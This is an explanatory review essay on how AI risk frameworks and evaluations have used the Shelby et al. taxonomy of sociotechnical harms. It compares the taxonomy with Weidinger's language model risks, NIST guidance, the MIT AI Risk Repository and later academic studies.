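# How AI evaluation and risk frameworks have used the Shelby et al. taxonomy of sociotechnical harms

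## What does the taxonomy classify, and how does it differ from Weidinger's list of language model risks?

The Shelby taxonomy classifies the harms that algorithmic systems do to people and societies into five categories and twenty sub-types. An algorithmic system here means any software that ranks, recommends, classifies, predicts or generates, so the taxonomy covers search engines and programs that screen job applicants as well as voice assistants and language models. Renee Shelby, a researcher at Google, wrote it with ten co-authors from Google, McGill University and the Australian National University. They posted a preprint in October 2022 and presented the finished paper in August 2023 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics run by the professional associations AAAI and ACM.

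Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) wrote *Sociotechnical Harms* to give product teams a general list they could use to check a system for everything that might go wrong. No such list existed. Research on harm was plentiful but scattered, much of it dealt with a single kind of harm, and different groups had different names for the same thing. They pictured the list's main user as "a practitioner with minimal knowledge of harms".

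Shelby et al. define harm as an adverse lived experience that results from a system's deployment and operation in the world. They call these harms "sociotechnical" because technical parts and social conditions produce them together. One of their examples comes from a study of online advertising, in which searches for Black-identifying first names brought up ads containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for white-identifying names did. The ad system produced this pattern, but the ads are insulting because of an old association between Black people and crime that no engineer created. A technical fix would not remove that association, so Shelby et al. argue that such harms also call for social and cultural change.

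### How the authors built it

Shelby et al. carried out a scoping review, a literature survey that maps what a field has written without trying to settle a question. Between February and July 2022 they searched the ACM's guide to computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "allocative harm", and found 85 research articles after removing duplicates. They found another 125 items by following up citations and searching the output of relevant organisations. They then dropped 38 that failed their criteria or had no full text, which left 172.

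Shelby et al. searched sources that included NIST (the US standards institute) and the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported AI failures). Their paper also cites NIST's 2022 publication on bias in AI. Where the taxonomy agrees with a NIST document, it may therefore have borrowed from NIST rather than influenced it.

Two researchers independently read the texts and recorded how each one described harm. They gave each new kind of harm a short label, or code, and continued until further reading produced no new codes. The team then merged near-duplicates ("physical harm" and "physical injury" became one code) and clustered the remaining codes, naming a cluster after its most cited term where one term dominated. They repeated the clustering three times. They also tested the draft with product managers, software engineers, user-experience researchers, and a group of ethicists and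 social scientists, and changed the wording in response to some of their comments.

Three of the taxonomy's five categories, representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm, reflect strong agreement in the literature about what the terms mean. Shelby et al. formed the other two themselves while sorting codes, interpersonal harm from 66 and societal harm from 68. These two are looser. Interpersonal harm, for example, includes both a man tracking a former partner through her car's app and a collision after a safety failure.

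### The five categories

| Category | What happens | Sub-types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational harm | A system portrays or classifies social groups in ways that reinforce unjust hierarchies | Stereotyping; demeaning; erasing; alienating social groups; denying people the opportunity to self-identify; reifying essentialist social categories | A classifier that knows only two genders mislabels a non-binary person |
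| Allocative harm | A system withholds opportunities, resources or information from disadvantaged groups | Opportunity loss; economic loss | A recruitment tool ranks men's CVs above those of other applicants |
| Quality-of-service harm | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; increased labour; service or benefit loss | A voice assistant understands a user only after the user changes dialect |
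| Interpersonal harm | A system damages relations between people, or a person's agency, safety, health or privacy | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | Shopping analytics reveal a daughter's pregnancy to her father |
| Social system (societal) harm | A system has large-scale effects on information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; macro socio-economic harms; environmental harms | Bots spread propaganda and fake the look of a broad consensus |

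The sub-types are divided further into specific harms. Privacy violations, for example, include non-consensual data collection, unwanted inferences, identity theft and several others. Shelby et al. see the levels as useful to different readers. Someone drafting policy can stay at the top level, while an engineer building a test dataset needs the bottom one. They also warn that the categories overlap. Alienation appears twice, once as the effect of an image description that ignores a person's group membership and once as the frustration of using a device that fails because of who the user is.

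Speech recognition shows how one fault can cause harms in several of the taxonomy's categories. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Shelby and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. That gap becomes a harm only when a person has to rely on the system.

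Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition failures left African American users feeling othered. Shelby and colleagues quote one participant who said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." The taxonomy classifies this as increased labour and the feeling of exclusion as alienation. Another user's dictated message came out as the opposite of what the speaker meant and wasted somebody else's time, which the taxonomy classifies as service or benefit loss.

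All of that is quality-of-service harm. If the same software is used in a video job application, its errors can count against the candidate, which makes the harm allocative. Shelby and colleagues say degraded service can lead to this, but they don't document a case of someone losing a job this way. They list court transcription errors under another sub-type, political and civic harm. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) later tested speech recognition on Black and white patients talking with home-care nurses, a setting where a garbled symptom could affect someone's health. An evaluator therefore can't tell which harm to expect from an error rate alone, and also needs to know who will use the system and for what.

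### Older words and three grades of uptake

Much of this vocabulary is older than the taxonomy, as Shelby and colleagues acknowledge. Barocas, Crawford and two colleagues distinguished allocative from representational harm in a 2017 conference paper. Bird and colleagues at Microsoft used the term "quality-of-service harms" in a 2020 report on Fairlearn, a software toolkit for checking fairness. Most of the representational sub-types, including erasing groups and reifying categories, go back to a 2021 workshop paper on image tagging by Katzman and colleagues. Hanna Wallach is an author of all three earlier works, and Shelby and colleagues thank both her and Barocas for help with their paper.

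The allocative sub-types also have precedents. Shelby and colleagues credit "opportunity loss" to a talk by Kate Crawford. Very similar wording appears in *Unfairness By Algorithm*, a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum that sorts the harms of automated decisions into loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment and loss of liberty.

Shared wording is therefore poor evidence of the taxonomy's influence. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) came out ten months before the taxonomy's preprint and already distinguishes "allocational" from representational harms. Like the taxonomy, it takes the distinction from Barocas and Wallach.

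Later documents may cite the taxonomy in passing, share its wording, or use it as a coding scheme. These are easy to confuse, but only the last applies the taxonomy. A passing citation lists or links the paper without organising anything by it, and shows at most that someone knew of it. Shared wording without a citation may come from Shelby and colleagues or from any of the people they drew on. Researchers who use the taxonomy as a coding scheme take its categories as a fixed set and sort papers, incidents or test results into them, so they have to read the definitions, decide hard cases, and find out where the categories fail.

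### Weidinger's list

Laura Weidinger and 22 co-authors, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, published their report on 21 risks of language models, grouped into six areas, in December 2021. A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It kept the six areas but renamed two of them. Its abstract still gives the number of risks as 21, but there are only 20 under its headings, because it merged two pairs of neighbouring risks and added one new risk, that human-like conversation makes users easier to manipulate.

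Both versions mark each risk as observed or anticipated. An observed risk is one for which evidence from language models already existed. An anticipated risk had not yet appeared in them, but the authors thought it likely enough to deserve attention, usually because of experience with other technologies. In the 2022 paper the headings split evenly, ten and ten:

| Risk area | Observed by 2022 | Anticipated in 2022 |
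|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech and offensive language; exclusionary norms; lower performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking sensitive information | Correctly inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law | None |
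| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Help with code for cyber attacks; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes through an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-like systems; drawing out private information; nudging, deception or manipulation |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental harm from operating models | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access to benefits |

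The pattern reflects what was known when the list was written. All the discrimination risks had already been observed, while most malicious uses were only anticipated. Weidinger et al. expected risks to move from the anticipated category to the observed one.

### Harms and risks

The Shelby taxonomy classifies harmful consequences, whatever caused them, while Weidinger's list classifies risks and groups them largely by how a model or its user comes to do damage. These are not quite risks in NIST's sense, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, because Weidinger and colleagues estimate neither. If a false story spreads online, Weidinger's list puts it under misinformation if the model made a mistake, and under malicious uses if someone used it to deceive people. The Shelby taxonomy counts both as information harms, since the public is misled either way.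 But it gives unequal performance a category of its own, whereas Weidinger's list groups it with stereotypes and hate speech as a form of discrimination.

Because the taxonomy lists consequences, it has no natural place to record whether a harm has happened yet. For example, Shelby and colleagues illustrate economic loss by quoting Weidinger's passage on language models that capitalise on artists' ideas without breaking copyright. Weidinger lists this as an anticipated risk, but the taxonomy drops that label and presents the passage alongside documented cases without distinguishing them. The example also fits its category poorly, because Shelby and colleagues define allocative harm as harm to historically marginalised groups, and artists as such are not one.

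*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define "harm". Shelby and colleagues do, and their definition requires an adverse lived experience. But they built their categories from this kind of literature, and some cases don't clearly fit the definition. For example, they describe the denial of self-identification as classifying people without their knowledge or consent. Someone who never learns of the classification has arguably been wronged, but it is hard to identify an adverse lived experience.

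### Scope, method and readers

Weidinger and colleagues' list is narrower than the Shelby taxonomy. It covers the operation of "raw" language models and, among applications, only general conversational agents. It leaves out models that combine language with images or robotics, risks specific to particular applications, and most of what happens before a model is in use, such as the working conditions of the people who label its training data. The Shelby taxonomy covers any algorithmic system and includes supply-chain harms such as labour exploitation and electronic waste, but it is less detailed. Weidinger and colleagues can explain why a model trained to predict likely sentences will sometimes produce false ones, an explanation too specific for a taxonomy that must also apply to self-driving cars.

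The two teams also used different methods. DeepMind's researchers began with workshops in which they tried to foresee problems, then filled the gaps by reading widely, including policy papers and news reports. This let them list harms that nobody had yet seen a language model cause. Shelby's team started from a known number of texts and could sort only the harms that other people had already described. An outsider can retrace this second method more easily, but it turns up few unexpected harms.

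Weidinger's group wrote mainly for organisations that develop language models, but also aimed to contribute to public debate. For the observed risks, they give evidence and possible mitigations, such as filtering training data or restricting access to a model, and they place much of the duty to act on developers. Shelby and colleagues wrote for product teams. They offer a shared vocabulary to add to an organisation's existing assessment process, and explicitly decline to say how a team should identify, evaluate or control the harms.

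### Is the criticism of model-focused lists fair?

Shelby and colleagues quote examples from Weidinger's work, but they class it with taxonomies that centre on a type of model. They write that such lists are highly useful to people concerned with a single model but less useful to those working downstream on products. A social media service runs several kinds of model at once, and much of the harm depends on how people use the service as a whole.

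This description is accurate, and Weidinger's group said much the same in its 2021 report, which states that it does not cover risks that depend on specific applications. It carries less weight as a criticism because the group had deliberately excluded those risks. The criticism is also weaker for products that are little more than a model with a chat window, which the group did include.

The Shelby taxonomy may not serve a product team much better than Weidinger's list. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls both taxonomies invaluable for mapping the landscape of harm but too broad for individual risk assessments, because the same behaviour carries different risks in different contexts. For example, false information may matter a great deal when a user asks about politics and hardly at all when the user wants a short story. Widening a list from language models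 to every algorithmic system doesn't solve this problem. Shelby and colleagues partly acknowledge it when they write that people anticipate harms best with a concrete use case in front of them. Their list can still alert engineers who might have thought only about accuracy to harms such as wrongful arrest and a stalker's use of a car app.

### What the authors say it cannot do

The 172 texts are mostly in English and mostly academic, with some reports from other organisations. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that this literature favours Western perspectives, which affects what gets recognised as harm. People who suffer a harm may also describe it differently from scholars, or no scholar may have written about it. The search ended in July 2022, when, they note, there was little empirical research on new systems such as image generators. Another gap they name is negative effects that "harm"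 is the wrong word for, such as the inconvenience that can follow when someone exercises a right to be forgotten.

Shelby et al. acknowledge that classification has drawbacks. A taxonomy directs attention to the harms it lists, so a team that works through the list may stop considering others. They also write that it would be a mistake to treat the list as final, or to use it alone to quantify how much harm a system may do overall. The taxonomy has twenty sub-types but doesn't rate how severe a harm is or how many people it reaches, so a system with two types of harm may be far worse than one with ten.

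## What have NIST's framework and later catalogues of AI risks taken from it?

The best-known frameworks and catalogues of AI risk have taken little from the Shelby taxonomy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cites the taxonomy in its 2024 guidance on generative AI but does not use it to organise the guidance. Researchers at MIT copied the taxonomy's harms into a large database of AI risks, but sorted that database with a scheme they adapted from Weidinger's list.

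### The AI RMF and its Playbook

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, three months after the taxonomy's preprint. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For a hospital that wants to buy speech recognition software, governing means deciding who is responsible for the software and what rules they must follow. Mapping means working out who will use it, on whom, and what could go wrong. Measuring means choosing tests for those risks, such as comparing error rates between groups of patients. Managing means deciding which risks to deal with first and whether to use the software at all.

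NIST groups harms by whether they affect people (including communities and society), organisations, or ecosystems, while the Shelby taxonomy groups them by type. A company's financial loss from its own faulty AI fits NIST's scheme but not the taxonomy, which covers only harms that people experience.

NIST's framework does share an idea with the taxonomy. Its summary says that AI risks can emerge from "the interplay of technical aspects combined with societal factors", which is close to what Shelby and colleagues mean by "sociotechnical". But in that summary NIST credits its definitions to international bodies such as the OECD and the standards organisation ISO, and names no academic research on harm. The idea is also older than the taxonomy. NIST recommends a 2019 paper on sociotechnical systems by Selbst and colleagues.

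That recommendation comes from the Playbook, an online companion to the framework with suggested actions and reading lists. On its page for the map function, *Map*, NIST advises teams to ask who or what could be harmed, when, and how. The Shelby taxonomy could help teams answer because it lists kinds of harm they might overlook. But NIST's first reading list on the "identification of harms" has three other works: a paper by Suresh and Guttag on where harm enters machine learning, one by Boyarskaya and colleagues on failures to imagine what could go wrong, and a Microsoft guide.

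The taxonomy is missing from the rest of the Map page too, although Weidinger's 2022 list appears there among readings on language models. Timing can't fully explain the omission, because NIST has added at least one paper from 2024 to the page's reading lists and could have added the taxonomy too.

### One link in the Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST applied the framework to systems that generate text, images, audio or video. The resulting document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, describes twelve risks and gives more than thirty pages of suggested actions.

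The Profile's reference list includes the taxonomy, and NIST links to it once in the main text, in the data privacy section on page 7. It is the last link on the page, so it probably belongs to the section's closing sentence, where NIST warns that models can make predictions from personal data that contribute to adverse decisions, "leading to representational or allocative harms to individuals or groups". For example, a model might infer an illness from someone's messages, and an employer might then reject that person. NIST doesn't explain the two terms there, but readers who don't know them can follow the link.

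The taxonomy is also relevant to other parts of the Profile, but NIST doesn't link to it in the sections on bias and environmental impacts, the suggested actions, or the appendix on governance and testing. In the bias section, NIST mentions representational harms and unequal performance, and the sources it links include its own 2022 publication on bias and two Bloomberg investigations. For environmental impacts, it relies on studies of the energy that models consume. Where NIST mentions representational harms in connection with hateful content, the nearest link is to Katzman and colleagues' paper on image tagging, one of the taxonomy's sources.

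NIST uses work by Weidinger's group more than it uses Shelby et al. It links to three of the group's publications, on four pages, in sections on topics including false output, privacy and information integrity.

The wording of one suggested action does resemble the taxonomy's. NIST advises organisations to compare a system's performance across demographic groups, "addressing both quality of service and any allocation of services and resources", and to measure how often its output denigrates people. This covers parts of three of the taxonomy's five categories. But NIST gives no source for the wording, and all of these terms were in use before Shelby and colleagues wrote. The Profile therefore cites the paper in passing and shares some of its vocabulary.

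In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping its twelve risks into failures of the model, misuse by humans, and risks to society or ecosystems, rather than by the taxonomy's categories. It says it derived this grouping partly from a UK government report on advanced AI. NIST puts harmful bias among the failures of the model. Shelby and colleagues would object, because they trace such harms to social conditions as well.

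### Twelve risks and five categories

NIST names some of its risks after an outcome, others after a source or after the thing at risk. The Shelby taxonomy names only consequences, so the two lists can't match one to one. Most of NIST's risks still have some counterpart in the taxonomy:

| Risk in the Profile | Nearest part of the Shelby taxonomy | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None | No clear place |
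| Confabulation (confident but false output) | Information harms; diminished health and well-being | Partial |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Stereotyping; demeaning; diminished health and well-being | Partial |
| Data privacy | Privacy violations | Close |
| Environmental impacts | Environmental harms | Close |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms | NIST merges three categories |
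| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement) | Loss of agency or control; diminished health and well-being | Partial |
| Information integrity | Information harms; political and civic harms | Close |
| Information security | None, though a breach can lead to privacy violations | No clear place |
| Intellectual property | Economic loss | Partial |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Technology-facilitated violence; privacy violations | Close |
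| Value chain (untraceable or poorly vetted components) | None | A cause of harm, not a harm |

The two lists differ most in how they treat bias. NIST's examples include image generators that show too few women as chief executives, language models that work less well in languages other than English, and discriminatory decisions that result from unequal performance. The Shelby taxonomy puts these in three categories. NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses, and it uses the same tag for all three. An organisation that has carried out several actions with that tag may therefore have tested for stereotyped images without checking for discrimination in hiring.

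NIST is also more cautious about when unequal performance counts as a harm. In another footnote, it points out that harm means making things worse than some baseline, and that people disagree about the right baseline when a system works better for one group than another. It therefore highlights examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without AI.

Whether a system causes quality-of-service harm can depend on what it is compared with. Shelby and colleagues count it as a harm when people have to change how they speak to a voice assistant, but those people may be better off than if they had no assistant. The harm is clearer if a clinic replaces human typists with software that mishears some patients, because those patients now get worse service than they did before.

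### Are the missing catastrophic risks a flaw?

The taxonomy has no sub-type for weapons of mass destruction or cyber attacks, each of which NIST treats as a separate risk. A team that relied on the taxonomy alone might overlook some of the worst harms a model could help someone cause.

The obvious defence of this is that Shelby and colleagues worked from existing texts. Their search ended before ChatGPT came out, when there were no AI-assisted weapons attacks for the literature on algorithmic harm to describe.

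That defence is only partly convincing, because NIST also limited itself to risks with some existing evidence, yet it put weapons first on its list. Its evidence came from studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. As of mid-2024 those studies had found little benefit over an ordinary search engine, but NIST still thought the risk worth monitoring. A list can rest on evidence and still include a harm that has not happened yet. Shelby and colleagues did this themselves when they borrowed one of Weidinger's anticipated risks.

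Relevant literature was also available. A paper by Barrett and colleagues on managing catastrophic AI risks, which NIST recommends in the Playbook, appeared in June 2022. Shelby and colleagues were still searching then, but their search phrases were unlikely to find it. The gap comes at least as much from the choice of literature as from any rule about documented harm.

The taxonomy could still classify the results of a catastrophe. Deaths from an engineered virus would count as diminished health and well-being, and the collapse of a payment system as a macro socio-economic harm. But it doesn't rate severity, so an epidemic would fall under the same sub-type as one user's anxiety. The omission is a serious problem for anyone who treats the taxonomy as a complete list of risks, but a weaker criticism of Shelby and colleagues, who warned against treating it as final.

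The omission matters more now than it did in 2022. According to slides NIST (2026) presented in March, the agency evaluates AI models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. In November it requested comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "Uplift" means how much a system adds to what its users could do without it, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now writes in places where it used to write "AI".

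### The order to revise the AI RMF

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. The taxonomy's societal category covers misinformation under information harms and climate change under environmental harms. Diversity, equity and inclusion, though not itself a type of harm, overlaps with representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms, which all concern how systems treat different social groups. The instruction therefore affects four of the five categories and leaves interpersonal harms, such as stalking and privacy violations, largely unaffected.

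It is hard to predict how much guidance would disappear. NIST would presumably have to reword the framework's call for teams that reflect "demographic diversity", but it could still advise organisations to check whether a system works equally well for everyone. The instruction also names only the AI RMF, whereas NIST cites the taxonomy in the Generative AI Profile.

NIST has not yet published the revision. It listed the revision among future work in its March 2026 slides, and its website still describes it as in progress. NIST plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

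The documents NIST has issued under the "super intelligence" name deal mostly with security. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on these systems and ways to limit the damage. A week earlier, it announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), separates cyber attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. These categories describe causes of harm, so they are closer to Weidinger's than to those of Shelby and colleagues.

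### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Peter Slattery of MIT and his co-authors released the AI Risk Repository in August 2024. They collected 43 published lists of AI risks, including the Shelby taxonomy, and copied the risks from each list into a public database, which had 777 entries in its first version.

Slattery and colleagues then sorted the entries in two ways. One scheme classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The other sorts risks by subject into seven domains. The team built the subject scheme by starting from Weidinger's 2022 list and changing it where the collected risks didn't fit. Most of Weidinger's six areas are still recognisable. The main addition is a domain for the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, which includes systems that pursue goals in conflict with human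 ones.

Slattery and colleagues thus started their coding scheme from Weidinger's list and used it to sort harms from the Shelby taxonomy, among other sources. Extracting and classifying each of the taxonomy's harms took closer reading than a passing citation would, but they did not structure the database around its five categories. Like NIST, the repository puts harms to social groups under one broad heading, discrimination and toxicity. Unequal performance has its own subdomain there, while unfair decisions and misrepresentation share another.

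## How have evaluators used the taxonomy, and what have they criticised or added?

Academic researchers have used the Shelby taxonomy more than NIST has. Citation counts can't show this difference because a paper that names the taxonomy once in a list counts the same as one that sorts every harm it finds into the sub-types. They also include self-citations.

Two projects show what using the taxonomy as a coding scheme requires. One is a review of harms to disabled people by three researchers who had no part in writing the taxonomy. The other is a survey of ethics measures, written mostly by the taxonomy's authors.

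### The disability review

In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) asked how sociotechnical harm, as Shelby et al. define it, appears in the lives of disabled people, and which disability communities and settings the research covers. They chose the taxonomy because it accommodates several kinds of criticism that often conflict. For example, some critics object that a system works worse for disabled people, while others think certain systems are unjust however well they work.

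Wang et al. searched the ACM's digital library for papers from 2019 to 2023 on disability, AI, and harm or bias. They limited the search to venues on ethics, accessibility and human-computer interaction, and added a few publications from elsewhere. They kept 76 of the resulting 423 publications, and excluded the rest mostly because these mentioned disability only in passing or said little about harm.

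Wang et al. then read the 76 papers for "harm scenarios", meaning comments or testimony from disabled participants or researchers that connect an algorithmic system to disabled users' well-being. They first gave each scenario every label from the taxonomy that seemed to fit. On a second pass, they either chose one root harm or split the scenario into separate harms. For example, study participants noticed that a chatbot kept describing disability as physical and visible. Wang et al. recorded this as stereotyping, and also as erasing people whose disabilities are neither. They identified 175 harms in total and grouped them into 48 recurring patterns.

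For each harm, they also noted whether it came from a real system, a research prototype or a theoretical scenario, a label the taxonomy lacks.

The coding depended heavily on judgement, so another team could reach different totals. The source papers rarely used the taxonomy's terms, one author did the annotation, and the team did not try to reach agreement on the labels. Wang and colleagues defend this as normal for interpretive research, in which conflicting readings can be informative, and they published their annotations for others to check.

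### What the review found

Interpersonal harms were the largest category, with 61 of the 175 harms. The largest sub-type was service or benefit loss, a quality-of-service harm, with 28 harms from 17 papers. Allocative harms made up 10%.

Many of the quality-of-service harms involve software that fails to recognise people. One wheelchair user reported that a computer's face recognition detected their cat but not them, and that they could usually get it to work by leaving the wheelchair and getting down on the floor. Wang and colleagues list this as alienation, though it clearly also made extra work for the user.

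Captions show how a standard test can miss a harm. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers have more trouble with missing punctuation than with misspelled words, but the word error rate doesn't reflect this. Two captioning systems could therefore get the same score even if one serves these viewers much worse.

Wang et al. found examples of every sub-type except environmental harm. They expect climate damage from training AI to affect disabled people especially badly, but no paper in the sample gave a direct example. This is probably because they chose venues that focus on individual users, and someone testing an image description app has little reason to mention a data centre's emissions. Wang et al. warn against reading their totals as a measure of how common each harm is, and the same caution applies to the small share of allocative harms.

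The sample also covers communities unevenly. Blind and visually impaired people appear in 23 of the 76 papers, more than any other group, partly because many of the papers examine computer vision.

### What the review added

Wang et al. describe three patterns that they could not find in existing taxonomies:

| Added pattern | What happens | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the user cannot verify | Software stands in for a sense, so the user can't catch its mistakes | A blind person can't tell whether an app has guessed a stranger's age or gender correctly | Quality of service or interpersonal |
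| Rushed or forced adoption | A cheap tool undermines better support that already exists | Weak translation software replaces human sign language interpreters | Quality of service |
| Legitimising the medical model | A system treats disability as a defect in the person | Diagnostic software ignores how autistic people understand their own lives | Societal (cultural) |

The second pattern would count as a harm even under NIST's more cautious view of unequal performance, because a Deaf person who loses an interpreter is worse off than before.

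Wang and colleagues also merged two of the original sub-types, increased labour and service or benefit loss, because they saw both as results of the same failure, which makes the user work harder when it is mild and makes the system useless to them when it is severe. With this merger and three additions, the taxonomy's 20 sub-types become 22 in the published review. An earlier draft with the same title (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2024) lists 24.

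The first pattern has two categories in the table because the review's introduction places it under quality of service, while the results place it under interpersonal harm. Wang and colleagues are similarly inconsistent about one of the original sub-types. In one case, moderation software mistook a Deaf streamer's sign for an obscene gesture and banned her livestream. They discuss this kind of mistake under demeaning social groups but list her case in a table under alienating social groups.

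Shelby and colleagues warned that their categories overlap. The overlap matters little to a product team looking for problems, since finding the same problem twice does no damage, but it is more of a concern for researchers who count harms, because their totals depend on where they put borderline cases.

### From measures to harms

Shelby and colleagues declined to say how a team should evaluate the harms on their list. Four of them took up part of that task with Leah Davis in *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025). They collected the measures that computing researchers have proposed for checking whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy, and examined which harms each measure could warn of.

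The reviewers searched for papers published from January 2017 to August 2023 and added others from citations and expert recommendations. They screened 1,618 papers, kept 257, and extracted 791 measures from them.

Rismani and colleagues borrowed terms from safety engineering to connect the measures to harms. An attribute is an observable property of a system. A criterion is the threshold for deciding whether that attribute is within safe bounds. A hazard is a condition in which an attribute is outside its expected range, which makes harm possible.

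Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares the two approval rates. The attribute is how the model distributes its decisions, the criterion is that the rates should be equal, and the hazard is the gap of 20 percentage points. If people are then refused loans because of the gap, the harm is allocative. If the decisions reinforce a stereotype about who can be trusted with money, they also cause representational harm.

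Rismani and colleagues assigned each measure a primary harm from the taxonomy's five categories, and a secondary one where it applied. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently and then resolved their disagreements. The lead author coded most of the rest.

They found that about 90% of the measures dealt with four principles: fairness (46%), transparency (21%), privacy (14%) and trust (11%). They also recorded which part or parts of a system each measure examined: 57% examined the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how people interact with that output. The imbalance was greater for fairness measures, 87.5% of which examined the model or its output.

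This is a problem if harm is an adverse lived experience, because most of the measures cover only what happens before anyone experiences it. Rismani and colleagues report that many measures are disconnected from where people experience harm, and that there is little guidance on thresholds. In the bank example, demographic parity would reveal the gap, but the bank couldn't use it to determine how large a gap should stop the model's release, or what happened to the people who were turned down.

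They also cite a criticism from measurement theory that many measures lack construct validity, meaning they don't accurately capture what they are supposed to measure. A better taxonomy can't fix this, because classifying a poor measure of fairness under "allocative harm" doesn't make it more accurate.

The study uses only the taxonomy's five broad categories, so a test for leaked personal data and a test for manipulation would both count as interpersonal. It also leaves out robots and other embodied systems, and with them many of the physical dangers that the taxonomy covers. Because most of the team had written the taxonomy, the study provides little evidence of whether other people would apply the categories the same way.

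### The same gap without the taxonomy

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a large survey from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) came to a similar conclusion without using the Shelby taxonomy to sort anything. They cite it only in passing, once in a list of earlier work on risks and once in a list of research on the gap between technical tests and social effects. For their own survey, they drew up six harm areas that largely follow the group's earlier list.

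Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and sorted them by harm area, type of output, and three layers of context. The first layer covers what a system can do, the second how people use it, and the third its effects on society. For misinformation, an evaluator might test how often a model makes false statements, then whether users believe them, and then whether trust in the news declines.

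They found few evaluations in the second and third layers. Three quarters of all the evaluations tested text. The 83 that dealt with representation covered few kinds of people, and 17% of these evaluations were about binary gender and occupation.

The two surveys overlap in subject but use different categories, and both found that researchers mostly test the technical parts of a system, so Rismani and colleagues' result is unlikely to depend on their choice of taxonomy. However, the choice does affect which harms are counted separately. Weidinger and colleagues group unequal performance with stereotypes and toxic content, so their total for that area doesn't show how many evaluations tested for quality-of-service harm.

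### Harms, wrongs and hurts

Diberardino and colleagues cite the taxonomy's preprint once, in a list of works on kinds of harm, and don't discuss it. Their complaint about undefined harm doesn't apply to Shelby and colleagues, who define the term.

Diberardino and colleagues' main argument is harder to answer. They follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a company has good reason to lay someone off and an automated system picks the right person, that employee is harmed but not wronged. If a hiring algorithm rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group, it wrongs the applicant, even if they disliked the company and are happy in a job elsewhere.

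Neither case fits the taxonomy well. Losing a job is an adverse lived experience, but Shelby and colleagues reserve allocative harm for disadvantaged groups, so the laid-off employee may not count. The rejected applicant seems to fit under opportunity loss but has suffered no adverse experience. Injustice is part of the definitions of two of the five categories, representational and allocative harm, but not of the general definition of harm.

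Feinberg also separates harms from hurts, which are unpleasant but don't set back anyone's interests. On his view, the irritation of repeating a command to a voice assistant might be only a hurt. Shelby and colleagues would count it as a harm if the assistant fails because of who the user is.

The best reply on their behalf is that outsiders can't easily tell hurts from harms. An example from Diberardino and colleagues supports this. A medical AI that doesn't explain its diagnosis may not bother most patients, but someone who has faced discrimination in health care may feel marginalised again and stop following the treatment. An evaluator would have to ask patients about their experience to find this out. Even then, people who have grown used to bad treatment may not report it, which is a problem for both Feinberg's definition and Shelby's.

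The distinction could still help a team using the taxonomy, because it suggests an order of priority, which the taxonomy lacks. Diberardino and colleagues advise designers to avoid wrongful harms first, and then foreseeable systematic harms. If developers can reasonably expect a system to wrong people, they shouldn't build it.

### Is reducing harm the right aim?

The title of Shelby and colleagues' paper ends with "Harm Reduction". Charley Johnson, who writes a newsletter on technology and power, thinks this kind of aim is too modest. In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Johnson (2023) compares the usual approach to whac-a-mole, in which a harm disappears for a while and then comes back. The essay doesn't name the taxonomy, which had appeared as a preprint three months earlier.

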